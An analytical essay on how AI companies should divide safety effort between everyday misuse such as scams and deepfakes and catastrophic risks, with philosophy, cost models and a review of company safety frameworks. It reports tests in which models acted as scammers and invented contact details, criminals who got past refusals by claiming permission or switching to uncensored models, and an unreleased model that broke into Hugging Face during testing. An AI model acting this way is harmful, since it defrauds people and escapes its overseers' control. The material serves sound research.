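T. M. Scanlon resisted this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his view, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject, and each person can object only on their own behalf. In his example, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. By the same reasoning,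 one death outweighs a million $500 losses, and so do 1,000 deaths.

This view runs into difficulty with risk, which is what AI companies mostly deal with. Suppose scams will cost one in ten of ten million people $500 each, and one of the ten million will die, but nobody knows who the victims will be. Each person has an expected loss of $50 from scams and a one in 10 million chance of dying. At the American value, avoiding that risk of death is worth $1.42 to each of them, so all ten million would rather avoid the scams. If 1,000 people would die instead of one, each person's risk of dying rises to 1 in 10,000, avoiding it is worth $1,420, and all of them would rather avoid the deaths.

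Some philosophers who share Scanlon's approach, such as Johann Frick in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), judge a policy by each person's prospects in this way. Scanlon himself, in his book, did not treat a victim's complaint as weaker just because the harm had been unlikely. He asked whether people had taken reasonable care. That test avoids banning every activity that might kill someone, but it leaves open how much care is reasonable, which anyone setting a safety budget has to decide.

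Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) argues that we may add up claims, but only those serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. His test is whether a person could permissibly put their own claim before a stranger's life. You may save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death. Headaches don't count against a death at all, because you may not let a stranger die to spare yourself one. A $500 loss presumably doesn't count either.

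| How to judge a million $500 losses | Against one death | Against 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Norcross, using the US value of a statistical life | The losses are worse | The deaths are worse |
| Scanlon, comparing actual victims | The death is worse | The deaths are worse |
| Frick, comparing each person's risk (ten million people exposed) | The losses are worse | The deaths are worse |
| Voorhoeve, adding only serious claims | The death is worse | The deaths are worse |

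All four agree about 1,000 certain deaths, so for a real catastrophe the philosophical dispute matters mainly when the deaths are unlikely. If there is only a one in 1,000 chance of the 1,000 deaths, the expected toll is one death, and the four disagree again.

Voorhoeve's view could change which everyday harms a company prioritizes. It would exclude most small thefts from the comparison and keep the severe cases, such as victims who lose their homes or develop a lasting mental illness. If one in 10,000 of the million scam victims became homeless, 100 people would have claims that might well count against a death, but an average loss of $500 would not show this.

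The middle view is weakest when the same choice comes up repeatedly. Joe Horton raises an objection of this kind, based on risk, in *Always Aggregate* (2018). Suppose the government of a country of ten million people must choose 100 times between preventing one death and preventing a million $500 losses, with random victims each time, and it always prevents the death. Each resident gives up an expected $5,000 for a 1 in 100,000 reduction in their risk of dying, which is worth $142 to them. In advance, everyone would have preferred the opposite policy. People who share Voorhoeve's view can reply that actual deaths matter more than prospects, but they then have to defend overriding that unanimous preference.

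### Many people at small risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Mothers under 30, for example, each had a low chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had about half of all such babies because there were so many of them.

Fraud may well follow the same pattern. Gallup's data imply about 15 million American victims a year. Suppose ten million especially vulnerable adults each have a 20 percent chance of losing money, while the other 257 million have a 5 percent chance. The vulnerable group would then have 2 million victims and everyone else nearly 13 million. A programme that halved the risk for the vulnerable would prevent 1 million cases, while a filter that cut everyone's risk by a tenth would prevent about 1.5 million.

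Rose used the term *prevention paradox* for the awkward fact that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. The filter would lower most people's yearly risk from 5 to 4.5 percent, a change few would notice or vote for. TU Delft gives a similar example of a car whose technical faults have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone each year. If 1,000 people own one, a death is unlikely in any given year, but if ten million do, about 100 people die every year, even though each car is no more dangerous than before.

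The paradox applies to catastrophe as well as everyday harm, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to put everyday harm first. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's main scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected epidemic deaths a year, which would raise the average person's yearly risk of dying by only about 1 in 680,000. That is close to the one in a million that HSE regards as very low. Epidemic prevention therefore offers each person very little, and it is also harder to defend politically because nobody can point to the people it saved.

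Rose's argument is about counting cases of the same kind, so it can't show whether a million thefts are worse than a death. It also leaves out who benefits. Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin warned in *The Inequality Paradox* (2008) that measures aimed at everyone may help advantaged people most and widen the gap. A fraud filter that works only on new phones, for example, would widen the gap by protecting mainly people who can afford one.

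### People being harmed now

For many people, the strongest reason to work on everyday misuse is that its victims already exist. A teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her can ask a company for help today, and it seems unfair to tell her that the staff are busy trying to prevent an epidemic that may never happen.

Regulators sometimes act for such people even when the average risk is so low that there seems little to gain. From 1994 to 1999, the yearly risk of dying from gas accidents in Britain was only about 1 in 1.5 million. HSE still enforced the rules firmly, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activities, even though deaths had been rare. In both cases the public expected special care from those responsible for others'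 safety. A company whose own image generator makes fake nude images of schoolgirls is in a similar position.

But fairness can also favour future victims. The people who would die in a future epidemic are as real as today's scam victims, though nobody can identify them yet. Many would probably be poor or elderly, and they would lose far more than $500. If fairness means giving priority to whoever would end up worst off, it often supports preventing deaths.

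Present victims have a stronger claim to help when the harm is severe, the company helped to cause it, and it can easily help. HSE's general approach shows one way to honour that claim while still using expected harm. It first sets a maximum risk that anyone should have to bear, 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, and below that level it mainly weighs costs against benefits. An AI company could similarly guarantee everyone some basic protection, such as the quick removal of sexual fakes, and divide the rest of its effort according to expected harm.

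### Which way each rule leans

| Rule | Which problem it favours | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain expected harm | Either | Depends on the probability and average size of a catastrophe |
| British-style group limit | Catastrophe, once the limit is exceeded | A limit for one factory has to make sense for AI |
| Dutch-style group limit | Catastrophe, strongly | Deaths must count for more when they happen together |
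| Weitzman's heavy tail | Catastrophe | Damage has no known low ceiling, and effort can reduce the worst cases |
| Irreversibility | Whichever harm can't be undone | Waiting has to bring useful information |
| Bostrom's priority | Existential risk, but not most other catastrophes | Future people count, and the effort really lowers the risk |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Everyday misuse | The catastrophe's probability has to be below the cutoff |
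| Norcross | Either | Depends on the number of small harms and their value relative to a death |
| Scanlon | Catastrophe | Complaints depend on actual harm, not on each person's risk |
| Voorhoeve | Catastrophe over small thefts | Severe everyday harms can still count |
| Rose | Broad protection against either | Most cases come from people at small risk |
| Fairness to present victims | Everyday misuse | The harm is severe, the company shares responsibility, and help is cheap |

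## Where does extra safety effort prevent the most harm?

The best use of a company's next million dollars depends on how much harm the money would prevent (its *marginal return*), not on which problem is larger.

### The next million dollars

For a safeguard on an AI model, a rough version of the sum is

harm prevented = H × b × (1 − s)

H is the additional harm people do each year with the developer's models, b is the share of that harm the new safeguard blocks, and s is the share of the blocked harm that happens anyway because people switch to another model. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer's models add $2 billion a year of fraud and $500 million a year of expected catastrophic harm.

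| Where the million goes | Yearly harm (H) | Blocked (b) | Happens anyway (s) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $2 billion | 2% | 95% | $2 million |
| Catastrophe, while substitutes are poor | $500 million | 2% | 40% | $6 million |
| Catastrophe, once open-weight models are as capable | $500 million | 2% | 95% | $0.5 million |

Fraud is four times as large a problem as catastrophe, but the developer prevents three times as much harm by spending the million on reducing the risk of catastrophe instead of fraud. That stops being true once attackers can download an equally useful model.

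The second million dollars spent on a problem usually prevents less harm than the first. If each further million prevents half as much as the one before, the first million spent on catastrophic risk prevents $6 million of harm, the second $3 million, and the third only $1.5 million, which is less than the first million spent on fraud would prevent. A developer with $3 million should therefore spend $2 million on catastrophic risk and $1 million on fraud.

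Some safeguards do little until they are nearly complete. For example, identity checks on a company's own website achieve almost nothing if anyone can buy access from a reseller who doesn't check.

### Where blocked users go

For organised scammers, s is probably high. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested ten models on a common marketplace scam, in which a seller offers free furniture, takes a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, with a second copy as the buyer. The instructions contained no tricks for getting past refusals, and the buyer still paid in advance 61 percent of the time.

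Grok refused in all 120 conversations, while the simulated buyer paid the open-weight model Kimi in 99. Buyers paid in 76 percent of conversations with the six open-weight models and 40 percent with the four closed ones. Real people might pay more or less often than simulated buyers. But running both sides of the conversations cost only about 2.5 cents per payment, so if one company's model refuses, a scammer can try another for almost nothing.

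A test of romance scams supports the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Francis, Jonathan Bright and John Gallacher gave 19 models ten attempts each. In 21 attempts the model e-mailed a request for a bank transfer, and all of those models were open-weight. Closed frontier models generally stopped earlier. The researchers had programmed the targets to comply, so the experiment shows what the models will do but not whether they would fool real people.

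Developers can't stop misuse of an open-weight model after they release it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that anyone who runs such a model can switch off the filters that come with it, and that nobody can monitor its use centrally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated criminals have both.

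Some direct evidence comes from *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), for which Biasini and colleagues at the security company Cisco Talos collected logs from criminals' computers of what they had typed into AI tools. Most got past refusals by claiming to have permission. One gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. A single case isn't enough to estimate s, and the logs probably over-represent people who persisted, since someone who gave up at the first refusal would leave little to find.

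Casual offenders may be easier to stop. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may not bother to install separate software, and Grok's output of sexualised images fell sharply when X restricted the feature. A million dollars spent on blocking such images could therefore prevent far more harm than a million spent on fraud filters, though both address distributed misuse.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this difference into a mathematical model of who loses out when a company withholds a powerful AI system. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, take 1.43 years. If the chance of finding one is constant over time, the share of a group still without a substitute after t years is

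e^(−t ÷ average time)

One year after the system is withheld, 39 percent of sophisticated attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still lack a substitute. So would nearly all casual misusers, because they hardly look for one. Withholding the system would thus hold back defenders more than the sophisticated attackers, who are the most dangerous. The search times behind these figures are illustrative, and Commey stresses that the result doesn't make release the better choice, because casual misuse or irreversible harm may outweigh the benefit to defenders.

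The benefit of extra effort against catastrophic misuse depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the gap at less than a year and shrinking. A filter on a closed model may therefore provide months of protection, which the company has to renew with each new model.

Removing harmful topics from a model's training data can still protect against misuse after people download the model. The same update cites evidence that this prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly than later adjustments do. It could work for a narrow subject such as making pathogens more dangerous, but not for fraud, because a model that had never seen a persuasive or affectionate message would be useless for most other purposes too.

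### Who else can stop it

Even if an AI model helps with a scam, an e-mail provider may filter the message, a phone company may block the call, the victim may grow suspicious, or a bank may hold the payment. A new filter on the model may prevent little harm if it catches mainly crude scams, because these other defenses would have stopped most of those.

In Squire's test, buyers who wanted proof that the seller was a real person they could trace paid in only 21 percent of the conversations where the seller went along with the scam, compared with 87 to 92 percent for other buyers. But Kimi invented a phone number in 16 conversations with these cautious buyers, and the buyer paid every time. Advice to ask for a phone number does little to protect buyers from a seller who can invent one, whereas a bank can check who owns the account.

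Stolen money often passes through the accounts of people whom criminals recruited with fake jobs or romances, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). Banks, unlike AI companies, can close those accounts, which hurts a scammer whichever model wrote the messages.

Fewer organisations can stop a bioterrorist than can stop a fraudster. Companies that sell custom DNA can screen orders and the police may hear of the plot, but an AI company might be the only one to see the planning. Its extra effort may therefore make more difference against bioterrorism than against fraud, provided the attacker uses its model.

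Outside funders of safety work have to account for what companies would do anyway. A charity that pays for a fraud filter prevents no extra harm if the company would have built the same filter to keep its customers.

The number of attackers also matters. If scammers all steal about the same amount, stopping half of them cuts losses by about half. Stopping half of the groups attempting a catastrophe also cuts the risk by about half when each is unlikely to succeed, for example when ten groups each have a one in 1,000 chance. But if each of the ten had a 50 percent chance, stopping five would lower the chance of at least one success only from 99.9 to 97 percent. Where one success does most of the possible damage, stopping only some attackers prevents much less harm as attackers become more capable.

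Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose 90 novices each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and ten experts each have a one in 1,000 chance. Blocking every novice cuts the risk by 8 percent, while blocking five of the experts cuts it by 46 percent. A company that judged its safeguards by the number of accounts it banned would still prefer to block the novices, because that bans 90 accounts instead of five.

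### Learning from results

Fraud teams can test whether their work is effective. In the earlier example, scammers make a million calls a year, and one in 100 succeeds. Analysts could apply a filter to half the calls and compare the success rates. If the filter cut the success rate by a tenth, they would need about 300,000 calls, or three and a half months of data, to detect the difference reliably.

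For the earlier example of a mass-casualty attack, with ten attempts a year and a one in 10,000 chance of success for each, the same test would take about three million years. Safety teams have to test parts of the problem instead, such as whether a model gives a novice a workable plan, and they can spend years on a measure that does nothing without finding out.

Work against fraud gets quick feedback, which favours funding it because money can be moved more easily away from measures that fail. However, scammers get the same daily feedback. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* describes defenders who use AI decoys posing as victims to waste scammers' time and gather evidence, and scammers who use their own AI to tell these decoys from real people. A fraud filter may need constant repair to stay effective. Someone planning an epidemic can't practise on the public every day, so a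 barrier against epidemics may last longer.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that most of the effort against misuse belongs outside the AI model, because harm depends on context. A criminal might ask a model to find an employee's public posts, and then to write a friendly e-mail mentioning them. A marketing department would make the same requests. Only the criminal's own software combines the pieces into an attack, so the model can't refuse the criminal without also refusing the marketers.

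*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, describes an even harder case for filters. The scammers spend weeks building intimacy by text before they mention an investment, so most of what a filter would scan is affectionate small talk.

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead strengthen defenses where attacks land. They would use e-mail scanning, browser warnings and secure operating systems against phishing, and controls on materials and screening of orders against biological weapons. They call this aim *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and keep working. They accept that refusals deter casual offenders, but think that limiting access to powerful AI is brittle, because one leaked model defeats it. Limiting access can also take tools from defenders while determined attackers build their own. In a follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute,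 Kapoor adds that governments have been slow to invest in resilience, partly because rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than rules for everyone.

They also reject calculations that compare expected harms. In their view, forecasts of AI catastrophe have no reliable basis, so governments should prefer measures that help whichever forecast is right. This is sensible advice for choosing among measures, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on them. A finance minister deciding between hospital generators and fraud police still needs some idea of how likely a long blackout is.

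The attacks of autumn 2026 partly support them. Stricter refusals at the leading companies wouldn't have affected the open models that some attackers used. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so ordinary security updates would have protected many of the victims.

The main reply is that some attacks leave no time to adapt. Intelligence agencies in five English-speaking countries warned in June that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years. On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC's advice included installing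 security updates within hours. A small clinic with no computer staff would struggle to do that.

Defenders are getting faster too. The makers of Linux, the free operating system behind much of the internet, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But a fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw on everyone else's machines.

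An epidemic is the clearest case for the reply. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month, and the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. Nobody can improvise a defence that fast, which is a good objection to waiting and reacting. It is a weaker objection to resilience as Narayanan and Kapoor define it, because their definition includes preparation. Stockpiled masks, better ventilation and systems that detect new diseases early all work from the first day if somebody has paid for them beforehand.

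Blocking access and building resilience can also support each other, because a delay gives defenders time to prepare. Commey considers a company that gives selected defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone. The head start works only if they finish strengthening their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

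μ is one divided by the defenders' average preparation time in years, λ is one divided by the attackers' average search time in years, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need six months on average, attackers need a year, and the head start lasts six months, the head start works 52 percent of the time. If attackers need only a month, it works 14 percent of the time, and making it longer would barely help. If defenders also needed only a month, it would work 50 percent of the time. So when substitutes are easy to find, spending money to help defenders prepare faster may do more than another month of secrecy.

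### Safeguards that serve both aims

A company doesn't always have to choose between the two problems, since some safeguards work on both.

| Safeguard | Everyday misuse | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Account monitoring and bans | Finds repeated scams and harassment | Finds attack planning spread over many conversations |
| Identity checks | Make it harder for banned users to return | Restrict risky biology and hacking tools to vetted users |
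| General misuse filters | Block openly malicious requests | Block openly malicious requests |
| Laboratory-knowledge filters | Almost no effect | Block help with dangerous pathogens |
| Image-abuse detection | Blocks sexual fakes | Almost no effect |

Separate teams can undervalue safeguards that reduce both everyday misuse and catastrophic risk. Suppose a million dollars would prevent $3 million of harm if spent on a fraud filter and $6 million if spent on a laboratory-knowledge filter. Spent on identity checks, it would prevent $2.5 million of fraud and $4 million of catastrophic harm, or $6.5 million in total. The fraud team would choose the fraud filter and the biology team would choose the laboratory-knowledge filter, even though identity checks would prevent the most harm overall.

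Companies can share software between everyday and catastrophic risks more easily than they can share staff, because a reviewer who can recognise a payment scam at a glance may see nothing odd in a question about growing a virus. If scam alerts outnumber biological ones by 10,000 to one, the most important alert could wait behind thousands of others unless the company puts biological alerts in a separate queue. Companies also can't apply measures that depend on accounts to a model running on someone's own computer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly notes that users of open-weight models can strip out the hidden labels that companies can add to AI-made images.

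### The cost of saying no

A filter turns away more honest people when the innocent version of a request is more common. Suppose a million people a month ask detailed questions about viruses and 200 million ask for help with a persuasive message. If a virus filter and a fraud filter each wrongly refuse 1 percent of their group, the virus filter turns away 10,000 people and the fraud filter two million. At $5 of lost value per person, the virus filter costs $50,000 a month and the fraud filter $10 million. The $5 average may be too low for the virus filter, though, because a few of the 10,000 may be working on vaccines.

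Refusals can make people less safe. Biasini and colleagues consider this the central difficulty in computer security, where testing a company's defences looks much like attacking them. Commey suggests measuring separately how much misuse a safeguard deters and how much it hinders legitimate work. For example, a safeguard that deters 30 percent of $100 million in casual misuse would save $30 million. If it also made $400 million worth of defensive work 10 percent less effective, it would cost $40 million, and the company would do better without it.

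A model can protect someone without refusing. In 88 of its 120 conversations in Squire's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 carried on as the seller but agreed to take payment only on delivery. That would keep a dishonest seller from getting anything, with little loss to an honest one. Counting only refusals would have missed most of the protection the model gave.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

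Some critics think frightening predictions already draw too much attention away from people AI is harming now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of Britain's House of Lords said exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. It also thought catastrophe was unlikely but possible, and noted that there may be no early warning.

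Critics also say that companies gain from the distraction. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors, and a debate about future machines is more comfortable for a company than a lawsuit over what its image generator has already done. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* goes further, arguing that the focus on extinction draws capital into the digital economy while people in poorer countries bear the costs.

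A commercial motive for warning of catastrophe is a reason to check a company's claims, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Companies also have a motive to play down the danger, since fear of catastrophe leads to demands for rules that would delay their products.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks draws people's attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated a set of outcomes, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they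 were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk did raise concern about existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms:

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First test | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12, not significant |
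| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36, not significant (second study) | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42, borderline (second study) | +0.11, not significant |

The table reports significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest study. Every group in that study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

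In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also concluded that warnings about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raise public concern more effectively than warnings about extinction.

These studies are good evidence against a simple version of the critics' claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or deepfakes. They are much weaker evidence about how organizations divide money. A survey respondent can raise one rating without lowering another, but a manager who moves an engineer from fraud to biological safety leaves fewer people working on fraud. The participants were also members of the public who had just read a few headlines, not executives or legislators who had heard the same warnings for years.

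Attention to catastrophic risk could either increase or decrease the effort spent on everyday misuse. Suppose a company has 80 people working on everyday misuse and 20 on catastrophe. If concern about catastrophe leads it to expand to 150 people, with 90 on everyday misuse and 60 on catastrophe, the share working on everyday misuse falls from 80 to 60 percent, but ten more people are doing that work. If the company instead kept its total at 100 and made the same 60/40 split, everyday misuse would lose 20 people, and critics would be right that concern about catastrophe had drawn effort away from it.

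The critics' argument can also apply when two ways of preventing catastrophe compete with each other. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from criminals may take money and political attention away from repairing weak computer systems. To test any of these claims, researchers would need budgets and staff numbers from before and after a surge of concern, preferably from companies or agencies where concern rose by different amounts.

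## Where do company frameworks and laws draw the line?

AI companies publish rules on which dangers can require them to delay a model or add protections. At the leading companies, those rules apply almost entirely to catastrophic risk. Separate usage policies prohibit customers from using models for scams, sexual deepfakes and harassment. American law has a similar split, while European law covers more of the harms that are spread across many people.

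### Three safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published rules for which dangerous abilities trigger which protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) applies to risks such as existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no figure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last revised April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) refers to harm at "severe scale", also without a figure.

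| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Size of harm | No number | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | No number |
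| What crossing a threshold triggers | Planned protections and public risk reports | Safeguards before release, and at the higher level during development too | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release |

The companies differ most on hacking. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it expects, so the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. Its earlier policy named the danger but left the threshold undecided, and the company dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic still tests models for hacking ability, but it hasn't committed to a particular response if a model does well.

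OpenAI's dollar figure could include many small losses, since the definition doesn't require them to come from one event. But fraud isn't among the dangers OpenAI tracks. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Fraud fits the last two conditions badly because scams are much older than AI, the losses build up gradually, and banks sometimes recover the money.

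### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching its next threshold. The February rewrite of the policy separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore says it "cannot commit" to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own.

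Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises specific protections once a model can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. These are filters, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways past the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic also commits to delaying development in some circumstances, for example if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

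Most changes since spring have been small. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log that it clarified the threshold for automated research in April, gave an oversight trust more power over external reviews later that month, and revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons in May. Before the May revision, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* described weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. By July the policy covered weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than the pandemic's. But to meet the threshold, a model must now be able to replace a scarce specialist, whereas the roadmap required only that it significantly help a team. The threshold now requires less potential damage but more ability from the model, so it isn't clear whether it has become stricter overall.

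In November Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused in large part by AI doing the research. If a measure of training scale and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would make it grow 81-fold, because two years of progress would fit into one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and doesn't consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

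Crossing this line commits Anthropic to doing ambitious security research, testing its models' behaviour, and keeping central records of all critical AI development, which AI will search for signs of trouble. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers such capable models and leaves out important information. The roadmap's targets were January 2027 for the central records and July 2027 for a broader security upgrade. Anthropic therefore declared the threshold met before it had planned to have all the protections ready, although the models it had in mind may not exist yet.

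OpenAI's thresholds affected its work more visibly in 2026. In August it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks, put its largest training run on hold and made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

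On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. In August, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The episode shows that a threshold can make a company accept large costs, but that it helps only if the company notices in time what a model can do. OpenAI has no comparable threshold for how well a model can run scams.

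### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is a borderline case, because the same ability could help a romance scammer rob one person or a government mislead millions. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among the dangers it tracked. It defined the highest risk level as a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under the framework, OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion.

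In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its existing guidelines.

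In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its list of dangers to research further. He thought including persuasion had been one of the best features of the original framework. The disagreement is partly about how persuasion does harm. If it works slowly and on one person at a time, investigations may be enough, because a company has time to spot misuse and respond. If a model could suddenly sway a whole electorate or a few people with control over weapons, an investigation afterwards would come too late.

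Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses this threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Even a million ordinary scams probably wouldn't meet that test. But the wording allows harm to be added up across many people, so this threshold comes closer to covering distributed harm than anything in the other two frameworks.

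### Usage policies and the Unified Harm Framework

Most everyday misuse falls under usage policies. In its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic (2025) explicitly separates weapons and autonomous research, which have capability thresholds, from fraud and inciting violence, which its Usage Policy covers. OpenAI and Google also forbid customers to use their models for scams or for sexual images of people who haven't consented.

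Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company enforces its policy. Smaller AI models scan conversations for particular kinds of misuse. When they detect misuse, Anthropic can change the instructions its model receives, stop the reply, warn the user or close the account. Before a release, staff test how the model handles subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm.

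Everyday harms can also change how a company launches a product. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic staff found that it could help people produce and spread spam. The company built new detection methods before launch and gave itself the option of switching the tool off for suspicious accounts. But this was a case-by-case decision. No published rule would require Anthropic to hold back its next model even if the number of accounts banned for fraud rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

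It can be reasonable to leave this to judgement, because scammers constantly change their methods and a fixed threshold could soon be out of date. But outsiders then can't tell whether a company has done what it promised, because it never promised a specific response.

Anthropic weighs these harms mainly with its Unified Harm Framework, which covers physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, as well as effects on individual autonomy. *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) adds factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed.

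Staff are supposed to use those questions to consider the size of a harm as well as its type, but the framework doesn't rank harms. Anthropic describes it as a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system, and has published no weights for the five kinds of harm.

The weight given to each kind of harm can change which problem ranks as worse. Suppose staff score a wave of scams 4 for economic harm and 2 for psychological harm, and a wave of sexual fakes 1 for economic harm, 4 for psychological harm and 3 for harm to autonomy. With equal weights, the fakes are worse, by 8 points to 6. If economic harm counts three times as much, the scams are worse, by 14 to 10. Two employees who chose different weights could both follow the framework faithfully and still disagree about which problem should get the next engineer.

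Publishing weights would also have drawbacks, because they would look more exact than the evidence allows and the company would have to publicly defend how much weight it gave to a teenager's humiliation. But staff have to weigh the same harms whenever they choose between the two problems, so leaving out the weights mainly hides how they did it.

### California's and New York's definitions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

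- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user
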